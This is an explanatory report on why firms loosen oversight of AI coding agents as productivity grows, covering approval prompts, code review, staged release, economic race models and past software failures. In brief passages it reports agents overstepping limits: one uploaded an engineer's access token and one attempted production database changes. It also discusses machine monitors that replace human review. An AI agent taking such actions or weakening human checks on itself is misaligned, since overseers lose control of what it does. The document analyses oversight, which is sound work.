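# Competitive Pressure to Loosen Oversight of AI Agents as Productivity Gains Grow

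## What oversight of AI agents consists of and why it slows work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as running commands or editing code. Agents are most visible in software development, with products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and its rival OpenAI's Codex. A person describes what the software should do, and the agent reads the existing code, writes the change, tests it and submits it. Oversight is any check, by a person or a machine, that can stop or correct an agent's work or actions. Firms designed most of the checks now in use before agents existed, for code that people wrote at human speed.

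An hour-long review adds little to two days of writing, but it accounts for most of the total time when the writing takes twenty minutes. The delay is then easier to see, and so is the gain from dropping the review. A firm may also fear that a competitor will drop it first. This fear may or may not be what leads firms to cut checks, since human checks can decline for other reasons, some of them good.

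### The checks on one task

An engineer might ask an agent to fix an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice when they press the payment button again.

Before the agent receives an instruction, an administrator or the engineer decides which files, networks and passwords it can reach. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft guide to secure development from the US standards agency, recommends keeping development systems apart from the live ("production") system and giving people and tools only the access they need. An agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the live payment database, cannot damage that database even if it misreads the task and nobody notices in time. But sandboxing also gets in the way of useful work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and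 anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

The engineer can then ask for a plan. In the planning mode that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documents, the agent reads the code and writes a proposal, and the software normally blocks edits until the engineer approves it. Suppose the agent proposes to grey out the button after one press. An engineer who knows that the server itself accepts the same payment twice will reject this after reading a page. Before any work begins, *Waypoint* (2026), a design for this stage, sets out the agent's assumptions, its decisions and the conditions that the finished work has to meet. The agent may still depart from an approved plan, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) lists assuming that it hasn't among the shortcuts developers take when they review its work.

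Once the agent starts work, the engineer oversees it through approval prompts. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the engineer allows or refuses each one. These prompts cover harm that reading the code afterwards would not reveal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the resulting code. For example, the shop's agent might try to reproduce the fault by charging real customers' cards, and the finished fix would look the same. Anthropic's internal log of such behaviour includes an engineer's access token uploaded to a computing cluster and attempted changes to a production database. But someone has to be there to answer the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*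 (2026) notes that a user cannot start a large task and walk away if the agent requests approval for every command. If an engineer goes to lunch, the agent may stop after five minutes and wait until they return.

The agent submits its fix as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. Before the change is merged, someone other than its author reads it in a code review. Google requires, among other approvals, that another engineer confirm that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims. A reviewer can find a wrong calculation, a case the tests omit, or an unrelated and unrequested rewrite. The reading is slow and often has to be repeated. When a reviewer asks for a correction, the agent may also alter other parts of the change, so developers reread all of it, as Dhanorkar and colleagues describe. Agents also make it less clear who the author is. If the records name the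 agent as author, the engineer who instructed it can count as the independent reviewer, even though nobody outside the task has looked at the code.

Security review looks more narrowly for weaknesses an attacker could use. A fix for the double charge might write card numbers into a log file, or let one customer cancel another's payment. According to UC Davis' *Practice #12*, the university's guidance for its developers, the reviewer is typically a senior developer, and scanning tools help but do not replace manual analysis. CD Foundation's *Produce Well-Secured Software (PW)* reproduces a NIST task that is more permissive, at least for design review, because it does not require a human reviewer. The review can be done by a qualified person who had no part in the design, by automated processes, or by both.

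After the merge, a staged release sends the new version to a small share of users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines this as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. Software compares the new version with the old one, and if the new one does worse, it can reverse the release or call an engineer. This is meant to catch faults that appear only under real traffic. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. The comparison can catch only faults that affect the chosen measure. A test based on error rates would miss the shop's fault, because a payment that goes through twice looks like two successes.

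Staged release needs little human effort but still takes time, because each one has to run long enough to gather a representative sample. Google advises running only one at a time, so a firm that releases twenty times a day has at most 72 minutes for each. As output rises, there is less time for this check too.

The remaining form of oversight is monitoring after the agent has acted, through alarms, on-call engineers and, less desirably, customers who spot problems in their bank statements. Monitoring can limit a harm that has begun but cannot prevent it. Someone may also want to reconstruct what the agent did, which means working through long records. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five cooperating agents that produced a 7,230-word log in answering one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

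### What loosening can mean

A firm can loosen oversight by removing a check, applying it to fewer cases, giving it less attention or handing it to a machine. Claude Code has settings for three of these. One mode skips nearly all permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends it for isolated environments only. Another lets the agent edit files in its working directory freely but keeps the prompts for most other commands. In "auto mode", a second AI model decides in place of the user. Attention can decline without any change in settings. If an engineer still approves every prompt but reads them less carefully, neither the configuration nor the approval log shows the difference.

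Removing a check reduces safety unless another check would catch the same faults or little can go wrong. Skipping approval prompts, for example, is riskier on a laptop that holds the passwords to the payment system than in a sealed container with nothing valuable inside.

Applying a check to fewer cases can reduce safety, but it may also improve it. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), frequent or hurried approval requests lower the quality of review. The paper proposes letting routine work proceed within declared limits and reserving human judgment for cases where it affects the outcome. *Hedwig* (2026) also argues for selective, adjustable oversight over uniformly strict or uniformly permissive checks. The effect on safety depends largely on which cases the firm exempts. Exempting corrections to help pages adds very little risk, but exempting all changes under ten lines could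 let through a one-line change that switches off a fraud check.

Reviewing with less attention is the hardest way of loosening oversight to defend, because other people still rely on the check. Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when it gives the appearance of supervision without the conditions needed to act on it.

A machine reviewer's effect on safety depends on what it replaces. In auto mode, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. By default, it blocks production releases and stops the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, which protects human review. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise sessions start in manual mode. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement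 for people who had been skipping all prompts and arguably a step back for those who read each one carefully.

Real cases combine these forms. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product entirely with agent-written code. Human review of pull requests is optional, and agents do most of the reviewing, checking one another's work until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. Few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that the same practice would be irresponsible where output is low. This argument holds as far as mistakes are easy to correct, as they probably are in a test product used mainly by colleagues. It doesn't cover every mistake the shop could make, because the shop can refund a double charge but can't undo a leak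 of card numbers.

### What throughput measures record

Throughput is finished work per unit of time. Firms that use coding agents often count merged pull requests per engineer, and Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 a day for his team. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, uses a more careful set of measures. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey separates throughput from instability. The throughput measures are the time from a finished change to its release, the number of releases in a period, and the time needed to recover from a failed release. The instability measures are the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned and caused by an incident.

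In a count of merged changes, a faulty change has the same weight as a sound one. Suppose agents submit 50 changes and reviewers send back five as faulty. After those five are corrected and merged, the count is 50. Without review, the team merges all 50 at once, discovers the five faults later and merges five repairs, bringing the count to 55. The worse process has the higher count and reaches 50 sooner. The count also leaves out the faults that reviewers stop, because those faults are never merged.

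The instability measures recover some of this information, but late. They register a fault only once it forces a repair, so they miss security weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. *DORA metrics*, from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, still recommends watching the rework rate as an early warning of unchecked AI-assisted development. Harvey argues that speed and stability do not conflict, since teams that do well on one tend to do well on the other, and that small changes help both. But good teams may simply be good at everything, so a comparison between teams does not show what would happen if a given team stopped reviewing.

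### Four reasons why human checks decline

Competition between firms weakens oversight when a firm would keep a check if its rivals did, but drops it because they may not. If this is happening, checks should weaken most in markets where rivals are close, and soon after a rival speeds up or shortly before a contested launch. Firms with the same agents but no serious rivals, such as public bodies, should keep more of their checks. We would also expect managers to mention rivals when they explain the decision to colleagues, and to be willing to accept a rule that binds everyone. Competition among the vendors of agents can also weaken checks. Passi and Singh argue that market incentives reward seamless completion of work over work that people can inspect. A vendor that removes prompts to win customers changes the checks at thousands of firms, regardless of how much competition those firms face.

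Output targets inside a firm can produce the same decline even without competition. If managers reward merged pull requests, engineers have a reason to approve each other's changes quickly and to split one change into several. Harvey warns more generally that a team is more likely to game a metric when that metric is its goal. If a target is the cause, the decline should begin when the target is introduced, differ between teams that serve the same market under different targets, and be greatest before deadlines and performance reviews. It should also reverse if the firm drops the target. But a firm may set the target because of its rivals, so separating the two causes would require comparing firms that have similar targets but face different degrees of competition.

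Fatigue loosens oversight without anyone deciding to loosen it. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Part of this is tiredness and part is habituation, the decline in attention after many similar checks that found nothing wrong. The written rules stay the same and every change is still approved, but reviewers spend less time on each one and more often approve without a written comment. If fatigue is the cause, attention should drop as similar requests pile up and recover after a rest or a scare. It should also drop among hobbyists, who have neither competitors nor managers. Automated checks can have a related problem, since Google notes that operators may disable or ignore a staged-release test that raises too many false alarms.

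The innocent explanation for reduced human review, and the one a firm is most likely to give, is that an automated check has adequately replaced it. If so, the firm should have tested the check against human reviewers on the same kinds of fault before withdrawing the humans, and kept humans where the check did worse. Faults that reach users should not increase for a given amount of change, and the firm would have no reason to restore human review if competition eased. The replacement must also catch the same kinds of fault as human review. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, engineers at CloudKitchens, recommends staged release as a lighter safeguard as AI writes more of the code. Staged release works well against crashes and errors, but it would not reveal that new code stores card numbers in a log.

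Several of these causes can affect the same engineer at once, and some evidence cannot separate them. For example, *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, gives a single combined figure for people who cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. Lack of time may itself result from competition with a rival, a manager's target or the volume of code, and the figure does not distinguish between these.

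## Economic models of when competing firms cut checks

A firm has an incentive to cut checks even without a rival, and the incentive grows as agents speed up the work being checked. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours writing a change and a colleague spends two hours reviewing it. In 40 hours of work, the firm finishes four reviewed changes, or five if it skips review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour and review still takes two, the same 40 hours yield about 13 reviewed changes or 40 unreviewed ones. The gain from skipping review rises from one change to almost 27, so output triples instead of growing by a quarter.

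This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to describe the limits of running a program on many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents with the formula S(N) = 1/((1 − p) + p/N). In the review example, p is the share of the work that agents speed up, N is how many times faster they make it, and S is the overall gain. Writing took up 80% of the original ten hours and became eight times as fast, so S is 1/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3. As long as the two-hour review stays, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), or 5, however fast the agent is. In the paper, the fixed part is human thought about whatever is new in a task, which it concludes extra agents do not speed up. It adds that using agents to do more routine work in the same time partly gets around this limit. A firm that reviews everything gains less from this, because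 every extra change adds two hours of review.

The example assumes that people write and review in turn. If several agents write while a person reviews, the gap widens, because one reviewer can still pass only 20 changes a week, while output without review has no human limit.

Extra code changes are valuable only if they reach users who want them. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports estimates by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. After developers adopted autonomous agents, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. The paper's interpretation is that the bottleneck has moved to later stages such as review, testing and release. It also lists demand as a possible limit, and the estimates do not separate the two explanations. Where demand is the limit, a firm gains little by dropping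 review.

### A game between two firms

The arithmetic explains why a firm might want to cut a check, but not why two firms would both do so when both end up worse off. A small game with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Each firm either keeps its checks or cuts them, and the table gives their profits.

| | Firm B keeps checks | Firm B cuts checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps checks** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 13 |
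| **Firm A cuts checks** | A earns 13, B earns 7 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

A firm that cuts its checks while its rival keeps them releases faster and takes customers from the rival. If both cut, neither wins customers and both pay for more failures. Firm A earns more by cutting its checks, whether B keeps its own (13 instead of 10) or cuts them (9 instead of 7). B is in the same position, so both cut and earn 9, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their checks. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms would welcome a rule that forced them to keep their checks.

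If a firm that cuts its checks has to pay a liability charge, such as the damages it expects to owe people harmed by its software, the outcome depends on the size of the charge. With a charge above 3, cutting alone earns less than 10 and cutting alongside the rival earns less than 7, so both firms keep their checks. With a charge below 2, both still cut. At 2.5, a firm earns more by cutting if its rival keeps its checks (10.5 against 10), but more by keeping them if its rival cuts (7 against 6.5). One firm therefore cuts and the other does not, though the model does not determine which. Even with the charge, the careful firm earns less than its rival, 7 against 10.5.

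Real firms compete repeatedly, which can preserve their checks without any charge. Suppose each firm keeps its checks until the other cuts, and then cuts for good. A firm that cuts first gains 3 once and loses 1 in every later period, so it has no reason to cut if it values the next period's profit at least 75% as much as the current period's. But this requires that each firm can see whether the other has cut its checks, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether reviewers still read what they approve.

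*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose advances in a technology raise a disaster risk that they all share. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. If monitoring is poor, the firms enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will stop first. These firms are easier to help than those in the two-firm prisoner's dilemma because they need only good evidence that their rivals have stopped, whereas a firm in the prisoner's dilemma would cut checks even if it were certain that its rival would not.

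### Races to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of an AI race, though it predates today's agents. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and it chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

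In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the importance of skill. Beating a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is εse/µ. Lowering safety also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n with n teams. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en). With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. No team cuts safety when µ is at least en, which happens when skill matters enough relative to the number of teams and their enmity.

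Information raises the risk of disaster in this model. If all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety according to its lead over the second team, and is less careful when that lead is small. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption in a model of two states that trade safety against performance. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety gives a large advantage. Public information is safer than private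 information unless decisiveness is high, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. Whether labs should reveal their progress to each other therefore depends on decisiveness, which neither paper estimates.

For most firms that use coding agents, decisiveness is probably low. An online shop that releases a feature a week early rarely takes the whole market. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, fit these economic models better, but they too sell competing products side by side, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption of a single prize.

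How far a firm is behind also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a lagging state will cut corners if the rivalry is bitter and it is close to the leader. If the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is weak, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This supports the direction of the effect, but its size in an idealised game is weak evidence of its size in a company with customers and lawyers.

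### Harm that falls on others

A lab may go too fast for reasons other than its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into discounting (a preference for benefits that arrive sooner), externalities (harm that a firm causes but others bear), and a contest part that exists only when the lab has rivals. If most of the pressure came from externalities, a monopolist would cut checks too.

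*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) centres on external costs. In its model, a firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage, and checks the result when checking costs less than a set budget. Computing power lowers the cost of automation, while the cost of checking depends on scarce expert time and on how long a mistake takes to show. A compiler error appears in milliseconds, but a bad venture investment may take years to show. Some tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate them anyway.

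In this model, the resulting harm is (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the agents follow human intent. Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, people verify 600 of them, and τ is 0.95. The harm is 0.05 × 400, or 20. If agents then do 10,000 units while people still verify 600, the harm is 0.05 × 9,400, or 470. The agents' work has grown tenfold and the harm more than twentyfold, even though people do as much checking as before.

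A firm in this model spends on verification until the last dollar saves a dollar of expected liability. Its spending rises with the share of the harm it has to pay for and with the number of agents it runs, and falls as the agents become better aligned. So a firm that pays for its failures should check more as its agents do more. The review example at the start of this section led to the opposite conclusion because it counts only delay, while Catalini and colleagues treat verification as an expense and leave out delay. A real firm faces both, and we can't tell from theory alone which is larger.

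Catalini and colleagues also argue that rivalry drives safety to a minimum, but their formula is weak support for this claim. An actor's payoff is its own capability minus a rivalry term times the rival's capability. The actor cannot control the rival's capability, so the rivalry term does not affect its best choice. It would sacrifice safety even if the term were zero, because safety has no value in its payoff. Their argument from external costs is stronger and applies even without a rival.

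### Paying for careful work

Checks can also weaken because careful work becomes harder to reward. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model one firm and one worker, whose effort the firm cannot write into a contract. Careful work always produces a good result, but careless work also produces one with probability q, so a good result does not prove that the worker was careful. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both kinds of work easier, but careless work more so, citing evidence that AI tools mainly help people reach an acceptable standard.

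Suppose careful review takes 4 units of effort and careless review takes 2, with effort and pay measured in the same units. The firm pays a bonus only for good results, which a careful reviewer always gets and a careless one gets with probability q = 0.6. Being careful therefore raises the reviewer's expected pay by 40% of the bonus, so the bonus must be 5 to cover the 2 extra units of effort. If AI reduces the effort to 3.5 for careful review and 0.5 for careless review, the difference grows to 3 and the necessary bonus rises to 7.5. The firm must now pay more for careful review even though it takes the reviewer less effort than before.

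The firm may then stop paying for careful review. If a good result is worth 10 and the reviewer has no better job to go to, careful review earned the firm 5 before AI and careless review earned it 4. With AI, careful review earns it 2.5 and careless review earns it 5.5, so the firm switches to careless review. The firm gains 0.5 and the reviewer loses 1, so together they are worse off than before AI.

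The pressure in this example comes from the labour market, not from competition for customers, and it is strongest where workers have poor alternatives. The problem would disappear if the firm could observe effort directly and pay for it. A firm can partly observe review effort by recording how long a reviewer had a change open, but a reviewer can leave a change open without reading it.

### When firms have reason to keep their checks

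Firms that bear their own losses have less to gain from cutting safety checks. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who move faster by ignoring safety but risk a setback that would make them lose everything they have earned and harm nobody else. A firm is in a similar position if its agent might delete the firm's own database. If the agent might leak customers' card numbers, the firm bears only part of the loss, and how much depends on the liability rules. Bearing the full loss does not always deter firms from cutting checks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team suffers fully from a disaster, but the teams still cut safety when losing the race is bad enough. A start-up close to bankruptcy may reason the same way.

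Competition can even lead firms to keep their checks if customers can see quality. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers abandon any developer they find to be unsafe. Suppose the market is worth 12, checks cost 1 and unsafe development is twice as fast. Against a safe rival, a safe firm earns 5 and an unsafe one earns 8 if nobody finds out. Skipping checks is then less profitable than doing them once the chance of discovery exceeds 37.5%. In Catalini and colleagues' account, cheap unchecked work drives out checked work when buyers cannot tell them apart. If liability is real, they expect firms to compete on their ability to guarantee results, which makes good verification a commercial advantage.

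Checks also survive if they save more time on rework than they take. In the ten-hour example, suppose one change in ten has a fault that takes 25 hours to repair after release, which adds 2.5 hours to the average unreviewed change. If review catches every fault, a reviewed change took 10 hours before agents and an unreviewed one 10.5. With agents, the figures are 3 and 3.5. Review saves half an hour in both cases, so the apparent tripling of output from skipping it disappears. But if agents also make repairs eight times as fast, an unreviewed change takes about 1.3 hours, and review no longer saves time. Lopopolo's argument that corrections take little effort assumes a case like this. *Beyond Code Generation* also cites a 2025 DORA finding that AI adoption is associated with higher throughput but lower stability. This suggests that rework still takes significant time, although the data cannot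 show that AI caused the instability.

Finally, an automated check may be fast and accurate enough to remove most of the conflict. If a machine reviews the one-hour change in three minutes and catches the same faults, dropping the review raises output by only 5%. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents already meet every goal of code review at least as well as people do, and at lower cost. On this view, human review slows the work without giving real assurance, because people cannot easily find errors in AI-written code by reading a change on a screen. Catalini and colleagues object that an agent and a machine reviewer with similar designs tend to miss the same faults. A reviewer that misses one fault in five overall might miss four in five of those that a similar model makes. But they assume that the penalty for shared errors is large and do not measure it. The disagreement is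 about error rates, which a firm could measure for its own code.

Even a good automated check may not make the firm's products safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a result from a safety-performance model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. When safety becomes cheaper, firms may spend the saving on riskier, more capable systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the benefit. Safety improvements reduce risk once firms reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed. A firm with a better automated reviewer might likewise let its agents attempt more dangerous changes, and comparing fault rates only on the kinds of changes they attempted before would not reveal the added risk.

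### Data that would test the models

Most of the quantities in these models are private, and some are hard to measure even inside a firm. The table lists what researchers would need and which results would count against each account.

| Model | Data needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck arithmetic | Hours of writing, review and rework per change, before and after agents; value of additional releases | Output that reaches users does not rise when a firm drops review |
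| Two-firm game | Profits with and without checks, for each choice the rival makes | A firm that cuts its checks while its rival keeps them earns no more than before |
| Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | Gaps in capability between labs, safety effort before each release, and the market share that a lead brings | Safety effort does not fall when a close rival appears |
| Catalini and colleagues | Cost of checking each type of task, share of agent work checked, and share of losses the firm pays | Firms with more liability check no more than similar firms with less |
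| Fahn and colleagues | Pay linked to quality, pay differences within a job, and workers' alternatives | Quality bonuses hold up after AI adoption even where workers have poor alternatives |

A change in liability that applied to only some firms would be especially useful, because researchers could compare how much each group checked before and after the change. To isolate the effect of competition, they would also need firms with the same agents and liability but different numbers of close rivals.

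## Earlier cases of shrinking safety margins in software operations

Investigators of serious software failures can often obtain a firm's plans, messages and test results, which economic modelers rarely see. The investigators usually establish which check was missing, but less often why, and some firms never had the check. In each of the five cases here, software acted faster or more widely than the people responsible for it could follow, though none involved a coding agent.

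### How safety margins shrink without an accident

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) presents the best-known model of how safety margins shrink. The model places everyday work within three limits. Beyond one the firm goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the last the system fails. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures move work towards the point of failure. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs and tend to keep those that save money or effort. The safety margin, the distance between normal operation and failure, can therefore shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it.

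Layers of protection make shrinking safety margins hard to notice. If a firm has code review, automated tests and staged release, a team that stops reading changes carefully sees no harm as long as the tests and staged release still catch the faults. The people who run the tests may also be doing less because they assume reviewers are careful. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made separate decisions about passenger numbers, lorry loads, docking, schedules and crew routines, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

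Rasmussen argues that cost pressure in an "aggressive, competitive environment" created the conditions for the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Chernobyl fits this explanation poorly, because a Soviet state power station had no competitors. Rasmussen's model requires only a demand for output and a preference for less effort. Both exist in monopolies and public bodies, so a shrinking safety margin is evidence of pressure for efficiency but not of competition.

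The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle accident that killed all seven crew members. The accident began when a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. They analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, so the flights continued, and each safe return made the damage seem more ordinary. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for this process, in which a departure from the rules that causes no harm becomes the new rule.

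Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed their procedures, and that years of schedule pressure had shaped what they regarded as normal. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to the launch schedule. If she is right, a firm can loosen its checks under pressure without anyone writing a message that trades safety for speed. Her account also suggests that a loosened check may stay loose after the pressure has gone, because nobody remembers it as a departure from normal practice.

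### Checks the firm never had

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), traced the loss to a single server. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch turned that function back on.

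That function had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and did not test the old function again. The server therefore kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. While searching for the cause, its staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made them faulty too.

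Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. The new code was for a New York Stock Exchange trading programme that was approved on 3 July and due to open on 1 August. This schedule is the only sign of time pressure in the SEC's order. A broker that missed the opening might have lost orders to its rivals, so competition could have played a part.

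Most of the evidence points to poor practice rather than haste. Knight installed the code over several days, the obsolete function had been on its servers for nine years, and other groups in the firm had written procedures for such work. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk traded on leftover test data, and its response dealt only with that fault. But the SEC was enforcing a rule about controls and did not have to establish a motive, so the fact that it didn't mention haste is only weak evidence that there was none. According to the SEC, Knight paid $12 million to settle charges under the market access rule and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. By then it had merged with another trading firm.

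CrowdStrike had several checks on its updates but lacked the one that would have contained its mistake. On 19 July 2024, the company distributed an update to its security software, which runs deep inside Windows, that crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update used a detection feature that expected 21 inputs, while the surrounding program supplied 20. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the software never had to read it. The July update required the software to read that input, which caused the crash. An automated validator had approved the file because it, too, was written for 21 inputs.

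A staged release would have limited the crash to a small group of machines. CrowdStrike staged new versions of its main program but sent these smaller detection updates to all customers at once. The company said in a preliminary review that it had relied on tests from March, the validator and the success of earlier updates of the same type. Vaughan found similar reasoning at NASA, though CrowdStrike's staff, unlike NASA's, had no rule to depart from. Each update that caused no problems made the next one look safe, although none had used the faulty part.

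Attackers gave CrowdStrike a reason to hurry, since it uses these updates to respond to new methods of attack and customers are exposed until the updates arrive. Fast protection also helps to sell security software, but the company's analysis gives no evidence that rivals influenced the decision, and a company would be unlikely to volunteer such evidence. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, most of which CrowdStrike did not pay for. CrowdStrike introduced staged release for the updates, gave customers control over their timing and hired outside reviewers. It reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue in the following months, so even a failure visible to every customer did little to drive them to competitors.

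### A fixed date at TSB

Deadline pressure is much better documented at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it from computers run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new version of Sabadell's own system. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the PRA, the regulator responsible for the soundness of British banks, the planners worked "right-to-left", starting from a completion date at the end of 2017 and fitting the tasks into the time before it. TSB later acknowledged that the date had been based on very little information and had served as a "forcing mechanism" to make staff and suppliers work quickly.

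In July 2017, with testing months late, the PRA warned that the amount of work left for the final months "could put pressure on TSB to cut corners". In September, TSB postponed the move, but it announced a new target of early 2018 almost a month before its board approved a plan for meeting it. An outside consultancy had just estimated that acceptance testing, in which staff try out each function, would take another 33 weeks at the current rate, or 23 weeks, to the end of February, with a reduced set of tests. In its new plan, TSB included slightly more tests than the reduced set but scheduled almost all of them to finish by the end of December.

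The plan also contained principles meant to reduce risk. TSB would run fewer tasks in parallel, complete a clean trial transfer of data before the dress rehearsals, and repeat earlier tests in a separate phase to check that later changes had broken nothing. By January 2018, the bank's risk staff were reporting that an April migration would be difficult without departing from all three principles. TSB departed from them and migrated in April. The board noticed that the separate phase of repeated tests was missing and asked for an overall assurance that testing was adequate. It was told that the assurance would be available on the day of its decision.

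TSB moved its customers over a single weekend and had no way back to the old system. Lunn (2019) reported in *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown* that up to 1.9 million of them could not bank online, some for several weeks, and that the total cost to the bank was £330 million. The FCA, which regulates how banks treat customers, counted 225,492 complaints in its *Final Notice* (2022) and found that TSB did not return to normal operation until 10 December, more than seven months after the move.

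TSB's new system ran in two data centres that were supposed to be identical and share the work, but parts of them had different settings. TSB tested performance in only one of them. The FCA concluded that testing both together would probably have revealed a problem that later locked customers out of internet and mobile banking.

TSB's IT staff accepted this omission on a proposal from the supplier, a Sabadell subsidiary, without documenting it or referring it upwards. The only risk they considered was that the test might disrupt services already running on the new system. The law firm Slaughter and May found, in a review quoted by Tech Monitor, that this risk arose because TSB had no separate environment for performance tests. The deadline is not recorded as the reason for the omission, so although there is strong evidence that schedule pressure affected testing as a whole, the evidence is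 weaker for this test, which mattered most.

TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the review it had commissioned. Its board emphasised the inconsistent data centres, nine successful rehearsals and earlier transitions, and assurances from executives and suppliers that the system was ready. The PRA acknowledged that TSB intended throughout to migrate only when ready. This intention is compatible with Rasmussen's model, because people can require less work before they call a system ready as the date approaches.

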